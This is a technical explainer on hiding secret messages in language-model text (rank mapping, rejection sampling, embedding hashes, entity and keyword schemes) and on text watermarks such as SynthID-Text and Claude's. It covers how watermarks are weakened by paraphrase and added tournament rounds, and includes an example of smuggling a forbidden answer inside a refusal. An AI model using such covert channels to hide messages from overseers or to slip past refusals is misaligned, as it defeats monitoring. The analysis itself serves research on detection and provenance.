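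The stegotexts were also less probable on average than the secrets they carried, even when measured with Phi-3, a model that was not used to generate them. Someone who sees both texts can therefore usually pick out the original.

Norelli and Bronstein judged the quality of six models' output themselves, using the Caesar text and the boar prompt, and didn't test whether human readers found the texts natural. They rated only GPT-2 as poor, but their "good" ratings are generous, since Phi-3's text begins "xicoamer is a cuisine" and Gemma 3's contains "You'det need". Llama 3 took 5 seconds to hide the text on a laptop. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, took nearly a minute, and its output wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the wait.

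Several other conditions make the output odd:

- **Unfamiliar language:** a sonnet in Romanesco, the dialect of Rome, turned into garbled English, while a chess game and some Python code gave readable text.
- **Short prompts:** the first tokens of a text are the hardest to predict. The footballer passage starts with ranks 91, 158, 347, 31 and 14,474, and its stegotext opens with "Cooking cooking saunas centerpiece". Using the ranks in reverse order moves the worst ones to the end, and the text then opens with "I have tasted it."
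- **Strict formats:** computer code works badly as the visible text, because an unlikely token is often an error.
- **Endings:** the text stops when the secret does, unless the sender adds a few tokens of padding.

The method also depends on exact copying. Ghantous and Mantzaris recovered the secret in all 40 tests with unaltered text. Replacing or swapping tokens corrupted the recovered message in all 80 cases, with nearly every token wrong from the first error onwards.

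### RTMStega adjusts to entropy

RTMStega also maps ranks to tokens, but it avoids places like the word after "Gaius Julius". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, describe these steps:

1. The model reads the secret after a private prompt and records the ranks, as in Calgacus.
2. A Huffman-style code turns the ranks into bits, with short codes for low ranks. This compresses the secret.
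3. The program encrypts the bits with a key and cuts them into groups of three.
4. Before each new token, it takes the eight most probable candidates, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy.
5. If the entropy is at least 1.8 bits, the next group picks the candidate, from 000 for the first to 111 for the eighth. Otherwise, the program samples normally and hides nothing.

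The weather sentence, with 1.30 bits, would fall below the threshold. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) also hides bits in ranks only where entropy is high, but it chooses among 16 ranks, so each coded token carries 4 bits.

Jiang and colleagues measure capacity as the length of the secret divided by the length of the stegotext. With Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model based on Llama, RTMStega reached 9.7 to 17.3 percent, so the stegotext was about six to ten times as long as the secret. Meteor, Discop and a third method reached 3.0 to 5.9 percent. Calgacus always scores 100 percent on this measure when length is counted in tokens.

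Most of the threefold gain over the other methods may come from compression. Jiang and colleagues compressed the secret with a language model for RTMStega but used only character codes and Huffman coding for the others. At about 4.1 bits per character, a typical figure for a Huffman code on English letters, the attack order would take roughly 540 bits instead of 154. Discop could use the model's compression too, but the comparison didn't include that combination.

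RTMStega still distorts the probabilities, because encrypted bits select each of the eight candidates equally often. The divergence among those eight can reach 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 bits for one token, by Dai and Cai's formula. Three detectors scored only 49 to 57 percent, but they were trained on just 600 texts of each kind. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge having no proof of security.

### What a wrong key yields

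To a warden, "Fry one large onion" looks like cooking advice. If he suspects Calgacus and tries the prompt "How to make onion soup:", the model might rank the four words 2, 3, 1 and 1. Choosing words with those ranks, starting without a prompt, could give "I will be there". A wrong key can thus produce a sensible message, and the warden has no built-in way to check that it is false.

An attacker may still be able to guess the key. Trying every sequence of tokens is hopeless, but the key is a prompt, usually a natural sentence, and the stegotext reveals the prompt's subject. Norelli and Bronstein recommend adding a random string to the prompt, such as a ten-digit review number, and say that this eliminates the threat. However, ten random digits add only about 33 bits, compared with at least 128 bits in modern encryption keys.

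A warden who has obtained one secret and its stegotext is in a stronger position, because he can identify the key if it is on his list and then read everything else the sender hides with it. Ghantous and Mantzaris tried 60 prompts, many of them differing only by a typo or a punctuation mark, on 16 such pairs, and only the true key matched in each case. In a May 2026 post to a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter wrote that the method could equally well be called encryption, and described the original paper's security analysis as "fairly simple-minded".

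### How far deniability goes

Norelli and Bronstein also claim that the sender or receiver can deny the true message under pressure by handing over a false key. In their example, Carl knows that a cooking text hides an attack order and demands the key from Bob. The true key would reveal a plan to attack Cappadocia. Bob instead gives him the false key "This is a manual full of delicious dishes. How to make them delicious.", which decodes the text to a plan that starts "I will attack Poland without their army".

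The log-probabilities are −107 for the true order, −115 for the false one and −132 for the cooking text. Carl might accept the false order because, like most real secrets, it is more probable than the text that carried it. But the true order is about 3,000 times as probable as the false one (again assuming natural logarithms), so Carl would probably prefer it if he found both keys. The false order also rambles and includes a question about whether Poland has "a city and a bunch of towns".

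Bob can't simply choose a harmless message and compute a key for it. Ghantous and Mantzaris show that when keys are shorter than the message, there are too few of them to produce every possible message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token keys but 10¹⁵⁰ possible 30-token messages. Bob has to search for a prompt that happens to produce a believable message, and one successful example doesn't show how often this search will succeed.

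Even a good false key protects only the content of the hidden message, since Carl already knows that the message exists. Ghantous and Mantzaris add that an authoritarian government may punish someone merely because one key gives an incriminating text. A court that requires proof might give more weight to the alternative.

### Does the text still show what its author meant?

Norelli and Bronstein see the method as evidence of a "radical decoupling of text from authorial intent". *When Text Hides Text* (2026), a statement from Project CETI, the whale-communication project both belong to, reasonably says that nobody can tell at first glance which of the two texts is authentic. However, a language model can usually identify the authentic one.

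The process still involves human intent. Someone chose the attack on Caesar as the message and roast boar as the cover subject, and decided to hide one in the other. The recipe's sentences don't express that person's views, but neither did the innocent-looking letters that prisoners and spies wrote by hand. Language models now let people produce a cover text in seconds without any writing skill.

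Norelli and Bronstein extend the argument to all text from language models, saying that ordinary sampling also forces the model to accept words picked by something outside it, a random number. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because random sampling keeps "Caesar" more than 95 percent of the time. The facts to which a model assigns the highest probability therefore usually survive sampling, while Calgacus overrides them most of the time. The argument fits distribution-preserving methods better, because their hidden messages change the output no more than chance does.

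The paper also proposes defining a hallucination as text with no intention behind it, instead of as a confident falsehood. By that definition, a chatbot's correct answer could be a hallucination, but a deliberate lie could not. Readers would still need a word for confident falsehoods. For example, one of the paper's stegotexts states that the University of Cambridge "was founded in 1536", which is about three centuries too late regardless of what anyone intended.

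In their last example, a company's unrestricted model answers a forbidden question, such as how to tamper with a gas meter, and the company uses a small public model to hide the answer in a polite refusal. The user runs the same public model at home and recovers the answer, although that model might never have learned it. Norelli and Bronstein ask whether the public model can be said to know the answer. The ranks supply whatever the model could not predict, so a model that knew more about gas meters would need fewer bits from them. Recovering the answer is therefore not evidence that the public model knew it.

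A regulator with a copy of the conversation and the public model can decode the hidden answer as easily as the user can, because the key is the reasoning displayed before the refusal.

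## Messages carried by the meaning of sentences

Methods that hide bits in individual tokens need the text to arrive almost unchanged. With arithmetic coding, the receiver's model predicts each token from all the text before it, so one changed word alters the intervals for the words that follow. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "serious error propagation". *Anchored Sliding Window* (Yan, Meng and Murawaki, 2026) limits the damage by giving the model only the prompt, a short bridging text and the latest tokens. This helps with small edits, but a paraphrase changes the latest tokens at almost every position. It also replaces or moves the words that a synonym code depends on.

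A sender who expects the warden to reword her text can instead encode the bits in the meaning of each sentence. Most methods for this build on rejection sampling, which Hopper and colleagues used in 2002.

### Drawing sentences until one fits

The sender and receiver share a key and a function that uses the key to turn any sentence into k bits. Without the key, the function's output looks random. To hide the bits 101, the sender's program does the following:

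1. It asks the model for a possible next sentence, such as "The garden looks lovely this week."
2. It applies the function to the sentence. If the result is 010, it discards the sentence.
3. It asks for other sentences, always continuing from the same text, until one gives 101.
4. It adds that sentence to the letter and moves on to the next three bits.

The receiver applies the function to each sentence in the letter and reads off the bits.

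Each candidate has a 1 in 2^k chance of giving the right bits, so the program needs 2^k draws on average. At 3 bits per sentence, that is 8 draws, although about one sentence in 14 takes more than 20. The table shows the work needed for a 45-bit message, assuming 20-word sentences.

| Bits per sentence | Sentences | Average draws per sentence | Total draws | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2 | 90 | 0.05 |
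| 3 | 15 | 8 | 120 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 9 | 32 | 288 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 5 | 512 | 2,560 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 3 | 32,768 | 98,304 | 0.75 |

Every extra bit per sentence doubles the number of draws, so the capacity stays far below that of arithmetic coding.

To hide a message in the meaning of sentences, the sender needs only finished sentences, which any chatbot can supply. The receiver needs neither the model nor the prompt. Even the scheme by Pang and Bai that works without token probabilities requires an interface that accepts a random seed.

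### When rejection sampling distorts the text

When the model could write any of thousands of sentences next and none is very likely, the function divides them into groups of nearly equal probability. If 1,000 sentences are equally likely and each carries 3 bits of the message, the KL divergence is only about 0.005 bits.

The method fails when one sentence is very likely. Suppose a model answers a thank-you note with "You're welcome." 90 percent of the time. That sentence stands for one of the eight groups of three bits, and a random message needs that group one time in eight. The reply therefore appears at most 12.5 percent of the time, and the divergence is at least 2.25 bits for a single sentence. If every plausible sentence gives the same bits, the program may never find a sentence that encodes the bits it needs.

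A sentence should also not encode the same bits every time, because a warden could then notice that stock phrases appear too rarely. The sender can prevent this by including the sentence's position when computing its bits, but this doesn't help with sentences that are easy to predict.

### From exact words to meaning

A message hidden with an ordinary keyed function doesn't survive paraphrase either. Adding a comma to a sentence changes the function's output completely, and the new three bits match the old ones only one time in eight. That edit affects only the bits carried by its own sentence, but a paraphrase changes every sentence.

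In *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) replace this function with one that depends on a sentence embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To turn the list into a bit, the program multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative.

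The table uses invented embeddings of two numbers each, with weights of 1 and −2.

| Sentence | Embedding | Total | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train was late again. | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Once more, the train didn't arrive on time. | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| The concert sold out quickly. | 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Tickets for the concert went fast. | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Both paraphrases move the embedding by the same distance. The train sentence keeps its bit, but the concert sentence was close to the boundary and crosses it. The sender could reject sentences near the boundary, but would then have to draw more sentences.

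A locality-sensitive hash is a function that usually gives similar inputs the same output. If the weights are random, two texts whose embeddings are θ degrees apart get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180. A paraphrase 18 degrees from the original therefore has a 90 percent chance of keeping one bit, but only a 73 percent chance of keeping all three bits of a three-bit message.

Perry and colleagues also trained a version on one kind of text, such as the e-mails of the energy company Enron. This version uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which those texts differ most. The table compares the two versions when each passage carries one bit.

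| Measure | Random weights | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Bits unchanged by paraphrase, 1,000 replies to the same conversation | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Bits unchanged by paraphrase, 1,000 messages in one continuing conversation | 77.1% | 83.8% |
| Bits unchanged by paraphrase, shorter messages | 93% | 95–97% |
| Average draws per bit | 2.82 | 2.03 |

An even split would take two draws per bit. Random weights took more because most of the likely next passages fell on the same side of the boundary. PCA came close to an even split on the corporate e-mails it was designed for. A constant split of 77 to 23 would require 2.82 draws per bit, and forcing it to 50–50 would add a divergence of 0.22 bits per passage. After 20 passages, Cachin's lower bound on a warden's chance of missing the hidden messages would be about 5 percent. A warden without the secret weights couldn't test for this change directly, but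 the text would still differ from the model's normal output.

### Two definitions of robustness

Perry and colleagues define robustness through a game. The warden chooses a message, sees the stegotext and returns an altered version. He wins if the receiver extracts the wrong message. A scheme is robust if every efficient warden's chance of winning is negligible, provided that he stays within a limit on his changes. They propose two limits:

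- **Weak robustness:** the altered text must keep at least a given fraction of the original's runs of k consecutive symbols.
- **Strong robustness:** the embedding of the altered text must stay within a given distance of the original's.

The sentence "We will meet at the old bridge on Friday" illustrates the weak limit with words. It contains seven runs of three consecutive words. Changing "old" to "stone" breaks three of them, so 57 percent remain, whereas a paraphrase might keep none.

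Despite the names, strong robustness doesn't imply weak robustness. Inserting "not" into a long letter leaves most runs intact but can reverse the letter's meaning. Perry and colleagues consider the limit on meaning more realistic because they imagine a government that wants to destroy hidden messages without angering citizens by visibly changing what they write.

The proof of strong robustness assumes that texts within the distance limit almost always produce the same bits. The paper's hashes don't meet this condition, since even with the PCA version, 8.4 percent of the bits changed in the first test. Some failures are unavoidable because any hash that produces both 0 and 1 has a boundary between them, and a small change can move a nearby sentence across it.

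### Recovery after edits and paraphrase

In the main test, the researchers hid 3-bit messages in 20 texts and attacked between 1 and 50 percent of the passages. They recovered every message after a language model paraphrased the passages and after a program shuffled groups of words. Replacing words with synonyms in half the passages reduced recovery to 95 percent. Some of those synonyms were wrong, such as "non" for "not".

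This evidence is encouraging but limited. A method that recovers only 86 percent of messages would still recover all 20 about 5 percent of the time. The messages were also very short, and the attacks changed each passage separately, so the receiver always knew where one passage ended and the next began.

For comparison, Perry and colleagues built a scheme that slightly adjusts token probabilities to leave a statistical watermark for each 1 in the message. The message survived when they shuffled up to 20 percent of the text, but not when they replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased much more than 5 percent of it. Hiding 3 bits reliably took about 8,000 tokens, even at a setting that affects the quality of the writing.

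The embedding scheme cost less than one cent per hidden byte in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the text. With random weights, it cost 0.7 cents per byte. With PCA, it cost 0.35 cents when it succeeded, but 1 of 20 attempts reached the researchers' 10-cent limit because nearly all the likely continuations gave the same bit. Including that failure, the average with PCA was 0.85 cents. In normal use, when nearly all the likely continuations give the wrong bit, the program writes a passage with that bit and relies on error correction.

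At these prices, a 128-bit encryption key costs 11 to 14 cents. Perry and colleagues also suggest that a journalist could disguise sensitive files as stories and poems to carry them across a border. At one bit per passage, a 100-kilobyte file would need 800,000 passages and cost at least $700. Even if each were a single 20-word sentence, the passages would total 16 million words.

### Choosing what the sentence mentions

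Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Steganography*, hid the message in the entities a sentence mentions, such as people, places and times. They also considered embeddings but judged them too sensitive. They extracted entities from 12 million Chinese conversations and arranged them in a tree, where "Las Vegas", for example, belongs to "tourism location", which belongs to "location". The receiver can also use the categories to tell whether "Washington" is a person or a place.

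The program uses arithmetic coding to choose entities according to how often they appear in the conversations. An entity that accounts for one mention in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. One language model then writes a sentence with the chosen entities, and another checks that it contains no others. For the entities "Mr. Kee" and "many years", the checker rejected a sentence about teaching children because "children" also refers to people, and the next sentence because "farm" is a place. It then accepted "Mr. Kee fostered wisdom over many years."

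With ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, the method hid 28.5 bits per sentence, compared with 2.6 for arithmetic coding of tokens. But the method's sentences were longer, at about 72 tokens instead of 14, so it hid only about twice as much per token (0.40 bits compared with 0.18). The prompts for arithmetic coding also required particular words, which reduced its choices.

The researchers then changed the sentences and counted how many still decoded correctly.

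| Change | Arithmetic coding | One entity | Four entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a token | 3% | 93% | 81% |
| Delete a token | 1% | 84% | 58% |
| Replace a token | 2% | 84% | 56% |
| Swap two tokens | 1% | 85% | 56% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4 | 0% | 42% | 21% |

Paraphrasing did the most damage to the entities because it can turn "Las Vegas" into "the city" or add a new place. If each of four entities survived independently 42 percent of the time, all four would survive in only 3 percent of sentences. All four actually survived in 21 percent, which suggests that paraphrases tended to either preserve most of a sentence's content or lose much of it. More than 75 percent of the paraphrases closest in meaning to the original (BERTScore similarity above 0.9) decoded correctly.

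Bai and colleagues describe the stegotexts as indistinguishable from the model's normal text, but they didn't test this with a detector. Their measurements give a reason to doubt it, because the stegotexts had a perplexity of about 870, compared with 2,027 for ordinary samples, which means they were considerably more predictable.

### Keywords and the size of the vocabulary

Keyword methods specify more of the sentence. The survey by Yan and colleagues lists *Keyword-based robust linguistic steganography against paraphrasing attacks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) among the newer methods. An earlier system, LLM-Stega, hides the message in a choice of subject, verb, object and emotion. According to *Generative Text Steganography with Large Language Model* (2024), it works through a chatbot's ordinary user interface because choosing the keywords is separate from writing the sentence.

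Suppose each of the four lists has 16 words, so that each word chosen carries 4 bits and a sentence carries 16. If the message selects "fisherman", "repair", "boat" and "proud", the chatbot might write "The fisherman stood back and admired the boat he had repaired." If the warden changes "repaired" to "mended", the receiver can still choose "repair" as the closest verb on his list. The emotion is harder to recover because the sentence only implies it, particularly if the list also contains "happy".

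Lists of 256 words would double the capacity to 32 bits. But a list that long is likely to contain near-synonyms such as "repair" and "restore", and a paraphrase can easily turn one into the other. With shorter lists of clearly different words, the message survives more rewriting but carries fewer bits.

*Robust Multi-Bit Text Watermark with LLM-Based Paraphrasers* describes a way to hide one bit in each sentence. The method uses two paraphrasing models trained to write in recognisably different ways. One rewrites the sentences that should carry a 0, and the other rewrites those that should carry a 1. A classifier then recovers the bits from the rewritten sentences. Neither model has to change what the author wanted to say.

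Entities and keywords leave the author much less freedom. If Las Vegas encodes part of the message, the letter has to mention it, and the next sentence may have to mention the Taj Mahal. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated entities can make a sentence strange. A reply in a conversation must also answer the question, and a factual question may leave the author no choice of answer. Bai and colleagues give the example "1+1=", which has only one correct continuation.

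### Buying reliability with error-correcting codes

If a paraphrase leaves each bit unchanged 91.6 percent of the time, a 45-bit message arrives intact only about 2 percent of the time. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits that let the receiver repair some errors.

The simplest error-correcting code is a repetition code. To send 101 with three copies of each bit, the sender hides 111 000 111. If paraphrasing changes this to 110 000 101, the receiver takes the majority in each group and still reads 101. The receiver misreads a group only if at least two of its three bits change. The table shows the effect on a 45-bit message when each passage carries one bit and errors are independent.

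| Copies of each bit | Passages needed | Wrong bits after voting | Message fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 8.4% | 2% |
| 3 | 135 | 2.0% | 40% |
| 5 | 225 | 0.5% | 79% |
| 7 | 315 | 0.1% | 94% |

The sender therefore gives up six sevenths of the capacity to get a message through reliably. Better codes can carry more, in theory up to 0.58 message bits per transmitted bit at this error rate. At that limit, 45 bits would take about 77 passages, although short messages need more in practice. Perry and colleagues' software also offers convolutional codes, which mix each message bit into several neighbouring transmitted bits.

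The sender should scramble the bits with the key after adding the copies. If she encrypts only the original message, a warden who can compute the hash will see groups of three identical bits.

Error correction can't recover a message hidden with arithmetic coding after the text is paraphrased. Once the receiver's model starts making different predictions from the sender's, the remaining bits are right only about half the time, no better than guessing. STEAD therefore combines error correction with a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens over several passes instead of strictly from left to right. Qi and colleagues say that it withstands inserted, deleted and replaced tokens "to some extent".

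With a repetition code, the receiver also needs to know where each passage begins. Suppose the sentences carry 111 000 111, and the warden merges the first three into one that still gives a 1. The receiver then gets 1000111. He divides this into 100, 011 and 1, and reads 011 instead of 101. Sending each passage as a separate chat message avoids the problem, as long as the warden doesn't combine the messages.

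## Statistical watermarks: SynthID-Text and Claude

A company that runs a language model can mark the model's text as its own through the choice of tokens. The mark usually carries no message beyond its presence, so researchers call it a zero-bit watermark. *MirrorMark* (2026) applies this term to Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The detector needs only the text and the company's key, whereas the receiver of a message hidden with arithmetic coding also needs the model and the prompt.

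SynthID-Text replaces the usual random draw with a knockout tournament, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe as follows:

1. The program combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The program draws candidates from the model's distribution. The same token can appear several times.
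4. It pairs the candidates at random. The higher score wins each match, and chance settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses new scores. The last one left becomes the next token.

### One round with the weather sentence

Suppose the tournament for "The weather today is" has only one round, with two candidates, and the key gives "cold" a score of 1 and the other words 0. "Cold" wins if the program draws it at least once. The chance that it draws another word both times is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the probability of "cold" rises from 0.3 to 0.51. "Sunny" falls from 0.6 to 0.42 and "wet" from 0.1 to 0.07.

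*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a formula for one round:

new probability = p × (1 + g − r)

Here p is the token's old probability, g is its score, and r is the total probability of all tokens with a score of 1. For "cold", this gives 0.3 × (1 + 1 − 0.3) = 0.51.

A different key, or the same key after a different sequence of four tokens, would give different scores. The table shows the probability of "cold" for all eight combinations.

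| Scores of the other words | "Cold" scores 0 | "Cold" scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| sunny 0, wet 0 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| sunny 1, wet 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| sunny 0, wet 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| sunny 1, wet 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.405 |

The average of all eight is 0.3, the model's own probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates DeepMind's theorem that the average equals the model's own probability for any distribution and any number of rounds, if each match has two competitors. More competitors make the watermark easier to detect but distort the probabilities.

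Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal 30-round tournament would need more than a billion (2³⁰) candidates for every token, so it is easier to apply the formula 30 times. For example, if "sunny" and "cold" both score 1 in the second round, the probability of "cold" rises again, from 0.51 to 0.55, and that of "wet" falls almost to zero. After many rounds, one word usually has nearly all the probability.

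If the same four tokens occurred twice in an answer, the key would favour the same next word both times, and the text could get stuck in a loop. The program therefore samples normally if it has already used the preceding four tokens to mark a word in that answer.

### Scoring a whole text

The detector recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. Text without the mark should average about 0.5. For marked text, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the expected score in one round as

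(3 − C) / 4

where C is the chance that two draws from the distribution give the same token. If both candidates are the same, the key has nothing to choose between, and the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 three quarters of the time, because it scores 0 only when both candidates do.

For the weather sentence, C = 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the expected score is 0.635. If "sunny" had a probability of 0.98 and the other words 0.01 each, the expected score would be only 0.51.

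The next table shows what this means for a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts. The figures are approximate and assume a single round and the same distribution for every token.

| Length of text | Marked texts detected, weather distribution | Marked texts detected, "sunny" at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 16% | 1% |
| 100 tokens | 65% | 2% |
| 400 tokens | 99.9% | 3% |

The predictable text would need almost 190 times as many tokens to give equally strong evidence.

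Each further round adds evidence from the same tokens but leaves less choice for the next round. Omidi and colleagues cite DeepMind's result for 400-token answers written by Gemma 7B, a small Google model. With 30 rounds, the detector caught 85 percent of marked texts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best comparable earlier method caught 73 percent.

Replacing one token changes its own scores and the seeds of the next four, so up to five tokens no longer provide evidence of the watermark. Later tokens still do, so the watermark in a long text can survive the loss of a few words. A paraphrase leaves few runs of five tokens intact. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, found that the watermark became much harder to detect after a text was paraphrased,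 or translated into another language and back.

### How many rounds are too many?

Omidi and colleagues prove that, with a plain average, detection improves as rounds are added, then declines. Once a single word has all the probability, later rounds add only random scores, which dilute the evidence from earlier ones. With enough rounds, the detector would do no better than guessing.

They propose an attack based on this result. The attacker repeatedly samples the next token from the marked model and runs his own tournament among the samples, which adds rounds to the company's. Their proof concerns a detector that averages over all the rounds, but the company's detector would presumably score only the company's rounds. By DeepMind's theorem, an independent tournament with two competitors per match leaves the probabilities unchanged on average, so such a tournament shouldn't lower the expected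 score in the company's rounds.

A Bayesian score avoids the dilution. It estimates the probability that a text carries the mark, using marked and unmarked examples to learn how much evidence each round provides. Omidi and colleagues prove that extra rounds never make this score less accurate, although the improvement levels off and the calculation takes longer. *TextSeal* (2026) instead uses an average that gives earlier rounds more weight, because an estimate learned from examples doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of false accusations, which would matter in court.

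### The test on Gemini users

Before adopting SynthID-Text for its Gemini chatbot, Google sent some users' questions to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million answers. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, both in favour of the watermarked model but neither statistically significant. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. On Gemma 7B, tournament sampling increased the time needed to generate each token by 0.57 percent.

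This was the first large deployment of a text watermark that the researchers knew of at the time. The test is good evidence that users didn't notice a loss of quality, but thumbs ratings are a crude measure and wouldn't reveal most defects in style. Dathathri and colleagues do report one drawback, which is that answers to the same question become less varied, because the key favours the same word whenever the same four tokens come before it.

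### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on 14 August, describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text in which a key and the few preceding words determine the next word. Anthropic says that the method adds no hidden characters, and that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could identify a user, organisation or conversation.

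The announcement covered future models, with older ones to follow. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists 19 models, including several released before August, such as Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5. The mark applies worldwide to Claude's apps, the developer API and Claude Code. It also applies to nearly all the listed models when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the limits on which tokens the model can choose.

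The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reports that the mark applies to texts longer than 200 tokens. Neither of Anthropic's pages gives this threshold. The help page says that all text from supported models carries the mark, but that a very short passage may not give a reliable signal.

Anthropic gives "2 + 2 =" as an example of where the mark has no effect. In a tournament, both candidates would almost always be "4", so the key couldn't change the result. Facts and computer code therefore carry less of the mark than ordinary prose.

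Lightly proofread text also carries little of the watermark, so a detector is unlikely to flag it. If Claude changes 10 tokens in a 500-token draft, and each offers as much choice as the weather sentence, one round raises the average score from 0.5 to about 0.503. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would need about 0.552. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI-generated. That worry is justified for translations, because Claude chooses every word.

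A positive watermark test means only that Claude probably wrote or processed some of the text. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since another model may have produced it or somebody may have paraphrased Claude's output.

Few people can run the test. In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon". Its help page now describes a private preview for regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses. Stellman (2026) confirms in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still had no access on 20 November. Restricting access makes the watermark harder to remove, because anyone with a detector could keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the mark.

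Anthropic says its internal tests found that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it hasn't published the data. In Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response*, Alexander Cui of GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, says that quality "does subtly decrease". The article gives no measurements to support his claim, and DeepMind's theorem and the Gemini test are both evidence against it.

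### The EU marking duty

Anthropic introduced the mark to comply with Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December. A voluntary code published on 10 June helps companies show that they comply, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code asks them to combine several kinds of mark, including digitally signed metadata. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Those that signed the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

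A company's signature doesn't show that it already watermarks its text. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. Android Authority reports that OpenAI uses SynthID for images but not for text. Anthropic expects the other large developers to introduce their own text watermarks. Each would have its own key, so Claude's detector would not recognise text from Gemini, even though both use versions of the same method.

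### Marks that carry a number

A multi-bit watermark can also carry a number that identifies a user, a model or a date. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2026) describes two established ways to encode this number.

One way to encode a number in a watermark is to give each possible number its own key. A company with 16 models could assign one key to each. The detector would try all 16 and pick the one with the highest score, which gives 4 bits. A 20-bit user number would need more than a million keys, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try. Extra keys also make false matches more likely. If each key wrongly matches 1 percent of unmarked texts, at least one of 16 independent keys will match about 15 percent of them.

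The second method, position allocation, uses one key and divides the tokens among the bits. The preceding words determine which bit the next token helps to encode. The program uses the normal scores if that bit is 0 and swaps their zeros and ones if it is 1. The detector recovers each bit by taking a majority vote of its tokens.

With 16 bits in 400 tokens, each bit gets about 25 votes. The table shows how reliable this method is with one scoring round, if every token offers as much choice as in the weather sentence. In the last two columns, a paraphrase has made half the votes random.

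| Length of text | Each bit correct | All 16 bits correct | Each bit correct after paraphrase | All 16 bits correct after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | 92% | 26% | 75% | 1% |
| 1,600 tokens | 99.7% | 96% | 91% | 24% |

Real systems can do better by using more rounds or error-correcting codes, but long numbers remain difficult. Perry and colleagues' watermark-based scheme needed about 8,000 tokens for 3 bits. Capacity is also low compared with other methods that use token choices. Sixteen bits in 400 tokens is 0.04 bits per token, while range coding hid 3.57 bits per token with Llama 2. The watermark's capacity is lower because its detector is designed to work without the model or prompt and to tolerate some editing.

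Gloaguen and colleagues instead use every token to carry evidence about every bit. For a three-bit message, the key gives each word three random bits, and the program favours words whose bits match the message. To hide 010 in the weather sentence, one version of their method multiplies each word's probability by e^(δ × number of matching bits) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The setting δ controls the strength of the mark and is 0.5 in this example.

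| Word | Random bits | Agreements with 010 | Model's probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 101 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| cold | 011 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| wet | 010 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.24 |

If the program writes "cold", the detector counts votes for 0, 1 and 1. The third vote is wrong, but votes from later words can correct the error. The encoder also tracks the votes and favours words that add correct votes for the bits in doubt. In the researchers' own tests with messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits, the method recovered whole messages more accurately than eight earlier ones. Its advantage was largest for long messages and when the mark had to change the text very little. This example distorts the probabilities, but the paper also proposes a version built on SynthID-Text that preserves them on average.

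Gloaguen and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for testing accuracy only on marked texts. A decoder that takes a majority vote returns a number for any text, so a letter written without a model could appear to identify a user. They therefore test whether each bit's majority is larger than chance would produce. In an unmarked text of 400 tokens, about 95 percent of the bits should get between 180 and 220 votes for 1, so a count of 205 is not grounds for accusing anyone.

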